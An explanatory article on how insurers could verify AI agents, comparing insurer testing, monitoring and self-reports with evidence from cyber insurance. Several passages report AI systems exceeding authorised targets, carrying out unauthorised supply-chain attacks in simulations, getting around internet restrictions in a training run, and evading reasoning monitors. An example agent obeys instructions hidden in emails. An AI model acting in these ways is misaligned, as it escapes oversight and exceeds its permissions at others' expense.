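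Good internal results are harder to interpret than bad ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published at the model's launch in early September, reported a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. Six days later, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

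Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute then found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through software it depends on. The Institute's tests were simulations and measured something different from OpenAI's, so both results may be right. But an underwriter who saw only OpenAI's figures would have ranked the two models in the opposite order.

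### When the insurer does the testing

An insurer has good reason to test accurately, because it pays the claim if it misses a fault. It can also give every applicant the same test, whereas outside reports differ in scope and method. The applicant can't take the test twice and submit only the better result. Since the insurer sees the results and the later claims, it can gradually learn which results predict claims.

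Besides performance evaluations and red teaming, Trout and colleagues recommend "chaos testing" for some systems, in which testers deliberately break part of a system and watch how the rest responds. An insurer could feed the airline's agent a corrupted fare table to see whether it alerts the staff or keeps selling tickets at the wrong fares.

Several things weaken the insurer's incentive to test carefully, though. Managing general agents such as Armilla don't pay the claims themselves, so a bad test may cost them less. Insurers competing hard for customers may also lower their standards. And an insurer that pays for a thorough test risks losing the airline to a cheaper rival that uses the result for free. If the airline seeks quotes from three insurers, it may also have to undergo three tests. A single independent report that all three accept would avoid most of this duplication.

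#### The risk of finding a fault

Suppose the insurer's tester finds in March that the agent obeys instructions hidden in emails. The underwriter adds $5,000 to the premium, but nobody tells the airline why. In June, someone uses the same trick to steal passengers' records. The airline could argue it had relied on the insurer's test, and the passengers could argue the insurer knew of the danger and did nothing. Proeve warns of this risk and sums up insurers' resulting attitude as "Better not to know".

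The worry has some basis in US law, where someone who takes on a safety task for another can be liable for doing it carelessly if people rely on the work. Insurers try to limit that liability in their contracts. The Insurance Services Office's common conditions for commercial policies state that the insurer's inspections relate only to insurability and premiums, and that the insurer does not warrant that conditions are safe. This disclaimer may protect the insurer less against a claim by a passenger, who never agreed to the policy.

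A more practical protection is to send the airline every serious finding in writing straight away and make the repair a condition of cover.

Cyber insurers have gone ahead with monitoring despite the legal risk. Trout and colleagues describe a shift to "active insurance", in which the insurer continuously scans policyholders' systems and alerts them to new weaknesses. The legal risk seems to be more a reason for an insurer to have a clear procedure for acting on its findings than a reason to avoid testing.

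#### The fear of giving the insurer evidence

Applicants have their own reason to deny the insurer access. A log of misdirected itineraries helps the underwriter set a price, but the insurer could also use it to apply the exclusion for problems the airline knew about before the policy began. Trout and colleagues report that companies facing liability sometimes suppress the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and they see no reason why AI should be different.

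The policy could restrict how the insurer uses test data in a claim, with an exception for fraud. Or an intermediary could keep the raw data and give the insurer only a rating, as a credit rating agency does for lenders. Proeve favours an intermediary because he thinks neither side can build the system alone. The airline would still need to know whether the insurer could obtain the underlying records in a lawsuit, since their agreement may not bind a court.

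### Monitoring the system in use

Monitoring covers an AI agent's operation outside the few weeks of an annual test. The law firm Browne Jacobson, in an article on Mondaq, suggests that continuous monitoring could partly make up for AI insurers' lack of loss history. It would let them see the effects of model updates, new data and changes in customer behavior after the policy begins.

| Record | What it adds to an annual test | What it can miss |
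| --- | --- | --- |
| Logs of conversations and actions | What the agent did for real passengers, and which version did it | Harm that looks like ordinary business, such as a refund to a convincing fraudster |
| Incident and near-miss rates | Whether common errors are becoming more or less frequent | Errors that nobody noticed or reported |
| Change records | Whether the agent is still the one that the testers attacked | Changes that the supplier makes to the rented model without telling the airline |
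| Approvals and overrides | Whether staff still correct the agent | Whether they read what they approve |
| Usage figures | How much exposure the insurer has | Which uses could cause the largest losses |

Monitoring works best for frequent errors. If an agent handles a million conversations a year and invents a discount in one of every 20,000, it will do so about four times a month. At a rate of one in every 2,000, it will do so about 42 times. If software checks each discount against the fare rules, a month of records will usually be enough to tell the two agents apart without testing them on simulated passengers.

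Logs are much less informative about rare losses. Suppose an overnight refund fraud has a 2% chance of happening each year at one airline and a 10% chance at another. A year without fraud is then 98% likely at the first and 90% likely at the second, so it hardly helps the underwriter tell them apart. The two airlines' logs may look the same until the first attack, but a red team can stage one without waiting for a real attacker.

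An alert also does little unless somebody acts on it. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. The agent was not an insured product, but the same delay would be expensive for the airline. If a fraudster could steadily drain $500,000 over a ten-hour night, stopping him after 15 minutes would limit the loss to $12,500. If staff took another two and a half hours to respond, the loss would be $137,500. A $20,000 cap on nightly refunds would limit the loss more than the slow response would, even without monitoring.

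Some monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is about to misbehave. The GPT-6.2 system card, as quoted by thezvi, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests. For the refund agent, a record of each payment is probably more reliable than the agent's explanation of it, as long as the payment system keeps the record and the agent can't change it.

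Browne Jacobson wants insurers to judge the quality of monitoring, not just ask whether it exists. It expects monitoring to become something like a minimum requirement, and companies without it to face higher retentions, lower limits or no cover. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act also requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's life. However, the Act's rules are still coming into force in stages, and a refund agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

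Cyber insurance provides some support for insurers' own checks and monitoring. Trout and colleagues found that, among the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups by market share, the best-performing quarter had loss ratios (claims and related costs as a share of premiums) more than 20% below the market's. The gap between the best and worst quarters widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, during the ransomware surge. They think better selection of customers and continuing help with security explain part of the gap. That is plausible, but they ranked the insurers by loss ratio, so the best quarter would have looked better even if it had only been lucky. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of monitoring from that of everything else those insurers did.

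#### Who controls the records

If the airline keeps the logs, it can decide what to record, how long to keep it and what to show the insurer. Even an honest airline may switch off detailed logging because storage is expensive or the logs contain passengers' personal data.

Trout and colleagues hope that model suppliers and cloud companies will eventually provide much of the information. A supplier could tell the insurer which model version the airline uses, whether its content filter is on, how often the filter blocks requests, and how often the agent takes actions such as payments. The supplier's aggregate data could also show whether an agent that used to answer baggage questions has started giving financial advice. This would make changes harder for the airline to hide and reduce the cost of reporting them.

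The supplier isn't neutral either. If the policy excludes failures of the underlying model, the supplier's records could be evidence of whether its own model caused the loss. Those records may also end where the airline's payment system begins, so they might show that the agent requested a refund but not whether staff approved it. If a hidden instruction came from an outside web page, the page may have changed or disappeared by the time anyone investigates.

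The airline should also agree in advance what the insurer may do with the data during a claim. Browne Jacobson expects disputes over gaps in the logs, slow responses to alerts, and problems the company could have seen in its own records. An airline that ignores alerts from its monitoring system could be in a worse legal position than one that never had such a system.

### Costs for small and large firms

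Few prices are published, but it is possible to say who does the work and how the cost changes with the size of the firm.

| Check | Where most of the cost falls | Small firm | Large firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Application form | Staff time | Low, though nobody may know the technical answers | Low per agent, but gathering answers from many departments takes time |
| Governance review | Time of managers and underwriters | High compared with the premium, and there may be few procedures to review | Moderate, because much of the paperwork already exists |
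| Insurer's own test | Specialists or automated tools, paid for through premiums | Low if automated, probably too high if done by hand | Affordable, but several insurers may repeat the work |
| Continuous monitoring | Setting it up, storing data and answering alerts | Low if the supplier provides it, high if the firm has to build it | High at first, then spread over many agents |
| Independent red team | Skilled testers' time | Often more than the premium | Affordable for the riskiest agents, expensive for all of them |

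The cost of a test depends more on the system than on its owner's size. Suppose a travel agency with twelve employees pays $4,000 a year to insure its AI booking agent, an airline group pays $2 million a year to insure all its AI agents, and a red team charges each company $25,000. A 20% discount would save the travel agency $800 a year, so it would need about 31 years to recover the fee. The airline group would save $400,000 in the first year.

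Trout and colleagues acknowledge that thorough AI underwriting currently takes so much manual work that many customers couldn't afford it. Cyber insurers had a similar problem and partly solved it with automated scans of a company's internet-facing systems, which take minutes and let insurers sell more policies to small businesses. They still assess large clients with complicated risks individually.

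The same approach won't transfer directly to AI. Proeve points out that a public chatbot may reveal something about its resistance to prompt injection, but nothing about its authority, its data flows or the limits on what it can approve. The insurer needs answers from the applicant or data from inside the system to assess those. Trout and colleagues expect the tests to become cheaper as companies automate them, partly with AI agents.

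For the travel agency, a sensible package might be a short form with factual questions, an automated test run by the insurer, and basic data from the model supplier. A low cap on what the AI agent can pay out might reduce the risk more cheaply than another test. The airline group could add a governance review, its own incident logs, and an independent red team for the few AI agents that can move money or read sensitive records.

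The checks are more useful when an insurer combines them. If the airline states on its form that the agent can't pay more than $500 without approval, the red team can try to get it to pay $600 without approval, and the insurer can check the payment records for unapproved payments above the limit. The testers can use the incident log to decide where to start. The insurer can use change records to decide when to ask for another test, so that the airline retests after it connects a new payment tool but doesn't pay for an identical test in a quarter when nothing has changed. The airline would still need an occasional test on a fixed date, because attackers' methods improve even when the agent stays the same.

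Trout and colleagues expect that insurers would at first audit policyholders often and in depth, and so learn which safeguards reduce losses. Later, insurers would get more of their information automatically from model suppliers and cloud companies, and keep the heavier audits for high-risk or unusual systems.

Small firms could also share the cost of testing. If the travel agency rents its booking agent from a supplier with 3,000 similar customers, a $300,000 audit of the shared system would cost each customer $100. The travel agency's own form could then focus on what the agency has changed, such as the booking agent's instructions and payment limits. But if the audit misses a fault in the shared system, an insurer that covers all those customers could receive 3,000 claims.

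## Evidence on how well self-reports and outside checks predict losses

It is reasonable to assume that AI red team results are linked to insurance claims, but no public claims data supports this yet. A researcher could test whether an outside check of an AI system predicts losses better than the owner's own account by recording both for a large group of policyholders and comparing both with later claims. AIUC, Armilla, Munich Re and Testudo describe no such comparison in their public accounts of how they underwrite.

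A study of whether red team results predict claims would have to be large. Suppose 2% of firms whose agents passed a red team test make a claim each year, against 4% of those whose agents failed. A researcher would need to follow about 1,100 firms in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Armilla has drawn on about 500 evaluations. An insurer may also refuse to cover the firms that fail, and then it never learns how many of them would have made a claim.

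Cyber insurers have had longer to collect claims than insurers of AI systems, and since 2022 brokers and ratings companies have published several studies of what predicts those claims. These studies are the closest evidence available, but the outside checks they cover are mostly ratings and scans, which don't test a firm by attacking it.

### What questionnaire answers predict

Marsh McLennan, the parent company of the broker Marsh, has clients complete a Cyber Self-Assessment with hundreds of questions. Its April 2023 report, *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, matched the answers to US incidents between November 2020 and November 2021. It counted both paid claims and "notices of circumstances", which warn an insurer of an event that caused no insured loss. For each question, the report divided the incident rate among firms that answered no by the rate among firms that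 answered yes. A ratio of 2 means firms without the safeguard had incidents twice as often as firms with it.

The highest ratio, 5.58, was for hardening, which here means software that automatically enforces secure settings across a company's systems. In its press release, Marsh McLennan described firms with such tools as "nearly six times less likely" to have an incident. But 96% of firms said they had them. Overall, 9.6% of firms had an incident during the year. If that rate also holds for the firms that answered each question, an underwriter could roughly estimate a firm's risk of an incident from each answer.

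| Safeguard | Firms answering yes | Ratio | Implied incident rate after a yes | Implied incident rate after a no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic enforcement of secure settings | 96% | 5.58 | 8% | 45% |
| Tools that control administrator rights on staff computers | 35% | 2.92 | 4% | 12% |
| Advanced security software on computers | 82% | 2.23 | 8% | 18% |
| Target of fixing serious software flaws within seven days | 24% | 2.19 | 5% | 11% |

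A yes to the hardening question is almost uninformative, lowering the estimate only from 9.6% to 8%. A no is alarming, but so few firms gave that answer that a few incidents could change the ratio a lot. The question about fixing flaws is probably more useful despite its much lower ratio, because it identifies a quarter of firms whose incident rate is less than half that of the rest.

Self-reports predict some losses, even though firms know that insurers may see their answers. It is less clear whether the safeguards themselves prevented the losses, because the analysts considered each one separately, and a firm that enforces secure settings probably also fixes flaws quickly and trains its staff. A careless firm that bought hardening software because of the 5.58 figure might see a much smaller benefit.

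The results for multi-factor authentication, the safeguard at issue between Travelers and ICS, are mixed. Firms that said they required it for remote logins had fewer incidents (a ratio of 1.25), but firms that said they required it for administrators' accounts had slightly more (0.85). Marsh McLennan argues that the safeguard works only when a firm uses it everywhere. Consistent with this, the ratio rises to 1.44 for firms that answered yes to all three questions about it.

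Other explanations are possible. Larger firms may be more likely both to have the safeguard and to be attacked. Some firms may have installed it after an incident, since the report doesn't make clear whether they answered before or after it. Some may also have answered yes incorrectly. *Effectiveness of Security Controls* (Seymour and Woods, 2024), a presentation to US insurance regulators, cites research in which multi-factor authentication cut break-ins by 98.56% for accounts whose passwords had leaked. The safeguard therefore seems to work very well on individual accounts, even though a firm's statement that it has the safeguard predicts little.

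Newer results suggest that yes-or-no answers are becoming less informative. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that the share of firms with a target for fixing critical flaws rose from 53% to 89% between Marsh's 2023 and 2025 reports. Some of that rise must be real improvement, because insurers had made such safeguards a condition of cover. But firms had also learned which answers insurers wanted, and the answers alone don't show how much of the rise came from each.

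Asking how widely a company uses a security control still helps predict breaches. According to Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), each additional 25% of computers with endpoint detection, which monitors them for signs of attack, was associated with a further 10% drop in the likelihood of a breach.

The same research also produced the finding most relevant to red teaming. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that organisations that ran tabletop exercises and red-team tests had consistently better outcomes than those that didn't, and that penetration testing also had a relatively strong effect. Marsh reports that firms that regularly hold tabletop exercises and breach drills had 13% fewer material incidents. These findings all come from self-reports, and they compare firms by whether they tested their defences, not by what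 the testers found or who employed them. An underwriter can take them as a reason to ask about testing, but can't use them to judge how much more a good result is worth than a bad one.

### What outside ratings and scans predict

Ratings firms such as Bitsight continuously run automated "outside-in" scans of companies' internet-facing systems and turn the results into scores. A company can't choose the date of a scan or withhold a bad result, so scans avoid the main weakness of self-assessment. They also avoid a weakness of commissioned red teaming, which is that the applicant chooses the tester and the scope.

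Marsh McLennan's *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* (2022) matched Bitsight's ratings to 12,000 organisations that had bought cyber insurance through the firm. Using data from 2018 to 2021, the analysts took each organisation's rating at the start of a year and counted the malicious attacks it reported to insurers during that year. The sample had almost 16,000 company-years and about 375 incidents, a rate of 2.35%.

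Organisations with the lowest ratings (300–500) had incidents 4.8 times as often as those with the highest (750 and above). The ratio was 3.2 for ratings of 500–650 and 1.1 for ratings of 700–750. Because the ratings came before the incidents, this is better evidence of prediction than the questionnaire study.

The gap between this 4.8 and the 5.58 for hardening doesn't show that questionnaires predict losses better than outside checks. The 5.58 was the highest ratio among many questions, and when analysts test many questions, a few will look strong partly by luck. The two studies must also have counted different things, because their overall incident rates, 2.35% and 9.6%, are so far apart.

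Four components of Bitsight's overall rating, including how quickly a firm fixes software flaws, were more closely correlated with incidents than the rating itself, because the rating gave more weight to weaker components. An underwriter who sees only a summary grade could therefore predict incidents less accurately than one who sees a few well-chosen details. The same could be true of a certificate based on a red team report.

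#### Gallagher Re's studies

In *Can scanning technologies predict claims?* (2023), the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re used a statistical model to predict how often firms claim, but not how much their claims cost. For policies from an 18-month period, it combined Bitsight's data from the day each policy began with the claims that followed. It trained the model on 70% of the data and tested it on the other 30%, with no company in both groups.

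In Gallagher Re's analysis, revenue and industry predicted claims better than anything in the scans. Most of the scan data did not improve the predictions, but the speed of fixing flaws, exposed network ports and web security did. When Gallagher Re sorted the policies into five equal groups by scan results, the riskiest group had clearly more claims, but claims differed little among the other four, so the scans were mainly useful for finding firms with obvious weaknesses.

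A year of scans also predicted claims better than a single scan on the day cover began. A firm can prepare for a single scan, and bad habits such as slow repairs are easier to spot over a year. The result gives some support to repeated testing over a single test at the start.

Outside raters also disagreed with each other. Gallagher Re compared five vendors' rankings of the same companies and found large differences for many of them. An underwriter who prefers an outside view therefore still has to choose which rater to rely on.

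The follow-up, Gallagher Re's *Scanning the Horizon*, covered more than 62,000 companies in 67 countries and over 1,000 claims. Using scan data alone, the worst fifth of companies were 3.17 times as likely to file a claim as the best fifth. Adding basic facts such as revenue, industry and location to the model raised the ratio to 6.93. The model was again poor at distinguishing levels of risk among the better 80%.

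Gallagher Re estimates that insurers' loss ratio would have been 16.35% lower without the worst fifth of companies. If those companies paid a fifth of the premiums, they must have caused about a third of the losses. Dropping them would help the insurer but make nobody more secure. The insurer could instead keep them and roughly double their premiums, which would bring their loss ratio down to that of the others. Or it could require them to fix flaws faster, which might prevent some attacks, but the study can't show how many.

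Some of the predictors are clearly not causes. In the model, claims were more likely at companies where Bitsight's staff had helped identify the company's systems by hand, even among companies of similar revenue. This may be because the companies that get this extra attention are more prominent or have more complicated networks. Claims were also more likely when one email security product was visible from outside, possibly because visibility is a sign of poor setup.

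The data could also make a useful check seem useless. These companies already had insurance, so some of the worst applicants were never included. Seymour and Woods also point out that once insurers notice a warning sign, they avoid the firms that have it or make them fix it, which makes the sign look weaker in later claims.

Insurers use scans more to choose which firms to cover than to set prices. In 2023, Gallagher Re found that 23 of 34 insurers used scan data in underwriting but that few applied it directly to prices. This matches the evidence, which supports using scans to identify firms to question or refuse much more strongly than it supports giving a good firm a 5% discount.

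#### Criminal marketplaces

Marsh McLennan's *Quantifying the Cost of Cyber Risk* (2024) looked at another outside source, the "dark web", where criminals trade stolen data and access to companies. Among nearly 18,000 firms, those with a finding in a dark-web market had an insurance loss rate of 8.69%, against 3.61% for the rest. The ratio of loss rates was similar for firms with and without stolen login details, but 89% of firms had some, so this measure was useful mainly for identifying the 11% with none.

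Those rates don't account for firm size. A bank with 50,000 employees has more passwords to lose than a dental practice and also makes more claims, so size alone may explain part of the difference.

#### The vendors' part

Ratings companies have a commercial interest in these results. Bitsight supplied the ratings for Marsh McLennan's 2022 study but never saw the claims data, a sensible safeguard. The paper still reads partly like marketing, and recommends that companies focus their talks with insurers on Bitsight's measures. Gallagher Re presented its 2023 work as more objective than other public studies because those had vendors as partners. But it also used Bitsight's data, and it describes Bitsight as a partner in the 2024 study. Gallagher Re also sells services that help insurers use scans.

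The published numbers may be right, but vendors have little reason to publicise ratings that failed to predict claims. The published studies therefore probably make scans look somewhat better at predicting claims than they are.

### Both sources on the same firms

None of the seven cyber studies that Seymour and Woods list shows whether scans or questionnaires predict losses better for the same group of firms. Five used scans, one used a questionnaire, and one, by the insurer At-Bay, used both. The At-Bay result they report compares claims by email system, not the accuracy of scans and questionnaires. Companies that ran Microsoft Exchange on their own servers had a claims frequency of 0.19%, compared with 0.14% for Microsoft's cloud email and 0.07% for Google's.

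Seymour works for Coalition, an insurer that scans and monitors its policyholders, and the presentation describes self-reported answers as unreliable. It also includes the caveats that the studies use no modern methods for separating cause from correlation and that researchers can see only what external scans happen to show.

Marsh McLennan seems well placed to compare how well questionnaires and outside ratings predict losses, since it has both, along with claims data, presumably for many of the same clients. But its 2024 presentation still covers questionnaires and outside data in separate studies.

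An analyst could use Gallagher Re's method to compare application forms with outside scans. The analyst would first predict claims from size, industry and the application form, then add the scan and measure how much better the model ranked firms not used to build it. The analyst would then repeat the test, adding the scan before the form. An insurer already has the form, so it needs to know how much the scan adds. If both sources mostly flag the same firms, a scan could predict claims well on its own but add little to the form.

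An AI insurer should ask whether a red team report helps predict losses beyond what the application form already shows. Suppose the refund agents that fail red team tests mostly belong to airlines that also admit on the form that the agent has no payment limit. The test would look like a good predictor, but the insurer could have had most of the information for free from the form.

On the present evidence, it makes sense to use both self-reports and outside checks. The cyber studies do not establish that outside checks predict losses better than self-reports.

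### How wrong self-reports can be

Researchers can also check self-reported answers directly, without waiting for losses. US defence contractors that handle sensitive government information score their own compliance with a federal security standard, NIST SP 800-171. A contractor that meets all 110 requirements scores 110. Each missed requirement lowers the score, to a minimum of −203.

According to the US Department of Justice, the contractor MORSECORP reported a cybersecurity score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. The consultant had found gaps worth 252 points, compared with the six points implied by MORSECORP's own score. Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* reports that 78% of the required measures were missing.

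MORSECORP itself had hired the consultant in May 2022, according to an article on JD Supra. It didn't update its official score until June 2023, and the new score was still higher than the one the consultant had calculated, according to Arnold & Porter's *Civil Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025). In March 2025, the company agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the government's allegations. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes this as the first False Claims Act settlement based on a contractor's failure to promptly correct a self-assessed score after a third party calculated a lower one.

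The company's systems may have changed in the 18 months between the two scores, but a difference of 246 points is far too large to attribute to a few disputed requirements. Either carelessness or dishonesty could explain it. The outside check revealed a very poor result even though MORSECORP was paying the consultant. The government still had the old score on file for another 11 months, and an insurer would have been in the same position if nothing had obliged the applicant to disclose the new one.

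A single case can't show how large the error usually is. This case began with a whistleblower, and fraud settlements leave out contractors whose scores were accurate.

The government could produce a much better estimate. The Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center, or DIBCAC (2020), describes three levels of assessment. In a Basic assessment, the contractor assesses itself. In a Medium one, officials review documents and discuss them with the contractor. In a High one, they also check first-hand that the safeguards exist. Topics in a later presentation from the centre, by Spence (2022), include the ten requirements that contractors most often fail. The centre should therefore have both a self-score and a government score for many contractors, but no official comparison of the two seems to be public. A useful comparison would have to explain how officials chose whom to assess,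 because a sample of contractors already under suspicion would exaggerate the gap between the scores.

In a survey reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, 65% of contractors were very or extremely confident in their self-score, down from 89% a year earlier, even though scores had reached a record high. Perhaps contractors had become more honest as outside assessments approached. The survey was done for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to contractors and benefits if they worry.

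#### Cyber Essentials

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme comes close to the comparison an insurer would want between self-reports and outside checks. Its two levels require the same safeguards. For the basic certificate, a company completes a questionnaire and an assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an independent assessor also tests the company's systems. If companies at the two levels were otherwise alike, any difference in their insurance claims would come from the testing.

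The UK government has publicised a figure of 92% fewer insurance claims among organisations with the scheme's safeguards. That figure doesn't separate the scheme's two levels, so it doesn't measure what the testing adds. It may not measure the effect of the safeguards either, because companies that volunteer for a security certificate were probably more careful to begin with.

Separate claims rates for the two levels would also be hard to interpret, because companies that pay for Plus may be larger, have more sensitive data or be acting on a customer's orders. A fairer comparison would be between companies that moved from the basic level to Plus because a contract required it and similar companies that stayed at the basic level. If claims fell after the move, the insurer would still have to find out whether the tests had led to repairs or had only deterred companies that expected to fail.

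### Loss ratios of cyber insurers

Trout and colleagues attribute the wide gap between the best and worst cyber insurers partly to how well insurers choose clients and help them with security. The *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* from NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, lists 2024 loss ratios for the 20 largest groups, from 9.24% at Beazley to 96.26% at Starr. The best five average about 24% and the worst five about 85%.

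At-Bay, which combines insurance with security monitoring, had a loss ratio of 55.78%, worse than 12 of the other 19 groups. This is weak evidence against monitoring, for the same reasons that Beazley's result is weak evidence in favor of Beazley's practices.

One reason is luck. Beazley's premiums in the table were about $185 million, so a single $20 million claim would have added about 11 points to its loss ratio. The table also leaves out policies that foreign insurers sell into the US, so it may be missing much of Beazley's business.

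The groups also sell different products. An excess policy pays only after another policy has reached its limit. Insurers closed 514 excess claims with a payment in 2024 and 10,802 without one, according to the NAIC. A group that sold mostly excess cover could have a very low loss ratio in a quiet year without choosing its customers any better than other groups.

Differences in premiums can completely hide the effect of verification on loss ratios. Suppose two insurers have identical customers and each pays $50 million in claims. One collects $100 million in premiums and the other $80 million, so their loss ratios are 50% and 62.5%. The cheaper insurer then starts testing applicants, which cuts its claims to $40 million. If it keeps its premiums at $80 million, its loss ratio falls to 50%, the same as that of the insurer that charges more and doesn't test. If it passes the $10 million saving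 on to customers, its loss ratio is 57%, which is higher than the other insurer's even though it pays less in claims.

An insurer could learn more by testing a random half of its new policyholders, offering everyone the same terms and comparing the claims of the two halves. A lower claim rate in the tested half would show that testing makes policyholders safer, probably because they fix what the testers find.

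An insurer could check whether test results predict claims by charging policyholders the same price and comparing those who did well with those who did badly. But policyholders who did badly would start making repairs as soon as they heard, which would make the test look like a worse predictor than it was. Keeping the results secret would avoid that, but an insurer that knew of a serious fault and told nobody would risk the negligence claim that Proeve warns about.

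### From company networks to AI agents

A scan of the airline might find an unpatched booking server, but it can't detect the refund agent's permissions or decisions. Two airlines could get identical scan results even if one caps its agent's refunds at $500 a night and the other has no cap.

Cyber scanners can also compare a server's software version with public lists of known flaws. Seymour and Woods list several decades of public work on software flaws, including a national database that dates from the 2000s and a more recent government catalogue of flaws that criminals are known to exploit. There is no equally mature list for agents, and a fault in an agent may depend on the airline's own instructions, in which case a shared catalogue would not include it.

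Scans work best against attackers who search the internet for easy targets, because the insurer then sees roughly what the attackers see. Gallagher Re found a weaker pattern for email fraud, in which a criminal persuades an employee to send money. The worst 60% of companies had a raised risk of email fraud claims, whereas for malware the worst 20% stood out sharply. Gallagher Re suggests that human error is part of the reason. A passenger who persuades an AI agent to give an unearned refund is doing something similar, so the email fraud result may be the most relevant cyber result for AI, although it is the least favourable to scans. An AI agent can also cause a loss without any attacker, for example by inventing a discount.

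Predictors also go out of date. In the two years between Gallagher Re's studies, mobile app security became more important and exposed ports less so. An AI insurer that spent three years collecting claims might learn which weaknesses mattered in agents that are no longer in use.

The questionnaire results may transfer to AI insurance better than the scan results. Questions that split firms, such as whether they fixed flaws within seven days, were more useful than questions to which nearly every firm said yes. An AI insurer could therefore drop any question that 96% of applicants answer the same way. The MORSECORP case is a reason to check a sample of the answers.

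Red team reports are harder to study than scans because each one has its own scope, methods and scoring. Gallagher Re could pool data on 62,000 companies because Bitsight had measured them all in much the same way. For a comparable study of AI agents, testers would have to run the same set of attacks on thousands of agents, and insurers would have to share the claims that followed. The testers would also need enough inside access to record what each agent was allowed to do.

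## Whether a tester paid by the tested company is independent

A tester paid by the tested company may still report bad results. A consultant paid by MORSECORP calculated its security score as −142 instead of 104, but that consultant was reporting to MORSECORP itself. A company has a reason to hire a strict tester if it wants to find its own faults, but a lenient one if it wants a report to show an insurer. When the airline commissions a red team test of its refund agent, its engineers may therefore want a stricter tester than the manager who buys the insurance does.

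### Five kinds of independence

An outside tester can be independent of the airline in ownership, payment, scope, access and publication, and can lack any one of these kinds of independence while having the others.

| Kind | The tester has it if | How a tester could lack only this kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership | It belongs to neither the airline nor the insurer | The insurer's own laboratory tests whatever it likes and publishes everything |
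| Payment | Its income doesn't depend on the airline | The airline pays the fee, but the contract leaves every other decision to the tester |
| Scope | It chooses what to attack and how | A charity pays, but the tester may attack only the public chat agent |
| Access | It can get what it needs without the airline's goodwill | The tester may attack anything it can reach, but the airline opens only the chat window, for four days |
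| Publication | It decides what outsiders can read | The tester sees everything, but the airline decides who gets the report |

An outside evaluator can be independent in some respects but not others. Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* describes how developers can have Scale test their models and then decide whether to share the results with the US government's AI Safety Institute. Developers could therefore share only flattering results, even if every test were honest. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* explains that outside teams use their own methods in open-ended tests of particular capabilities. For GPT-5, OpenAI coordinated which areas were tested, including deception and offensive cybersecurity, so the testers had more freedom in choosing their methods than in choosing what to test.

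METR, the nonprofit investigating Anthropic's incidents, takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from free use of their products. But it depends on these companies much more for access than for money. According to NPR, METR said in one report that its free use of the products and its work with unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

Governments can also pay testers. SecureBio, the nonprofit that tests models' biology skills, belongs to a group that won a three-year European Commission contract to help monitor chemical, biological and nuclear risks from AI. No developer pays for that work. Unlike a private tester, the Commission also has legal powers under the AI Act to ask for access to a model.

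Independence of access also depends on who can see the tests. If a test runs on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to read the questions and prepare for them next time. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that without privacy for evaluators, it is hard to fully trust their independence or their results. Some tests can be kept private by technical means. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes three Google DeepMind employees who wrote of one such arrangement that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The secure computation for a confidential biosecurity benchmark took just over a minute. The refund agent would be harder to test this way, because the airline needs its logs to check what the agent paid out.

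### How findings soften without a lie

Suppose two honest red teams bid to test the refund agent. One would call an unearned $60 refund a critical fault, because the same trick might work for larger sums. The other would call it moderate, because $60 is not much money. Both ratings are defensible. If the airline reads sample reports and hires the second team for its leniency, the insurer receives an honest report from a tester chosen because it rates faults less severely.

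Competition for clients puts pressure on strict testers to relax their ratings. If a strict tester loses a fifth of its clients to lenient rivals every year, it has only about a third of them left after five years.

Hopes of repeat business can also affect smaller decisions. A tester with two days left may start writing the report instead of pursuing a promising attack on the payment tool. A draft that says "the agent discloses other passengers' bookings" can become "under some conditions, the agent may disclose booking details". Both can happen without anyone asking for them. Psychologists have suggested that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, however sincere they are. If the same is true of testers, appeals to professional integrity will do little, because testers already believe they are being fair.

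Evaluators of the largest models face similar pressure because they need access before a model's release, and the companies control that access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. An evaluator offered four days with a model has good reason to accept, even if that is too short, because it would learn nothing about the model by refusing.

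Testers also have a reason to be thorough, since missing obvious faults may damage their credibility with insurers. Evidence from credit ratings suggests that concern for reputation isn't always enough to offset the influence of payment. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency charged the companies it rated and the other charged investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. An underwriter could therefore ask what share of a tester's income comes from the applicant.

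### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' pay comes from factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed how auditors got their work and their pay, then measured the effects on their reports and on pollution.

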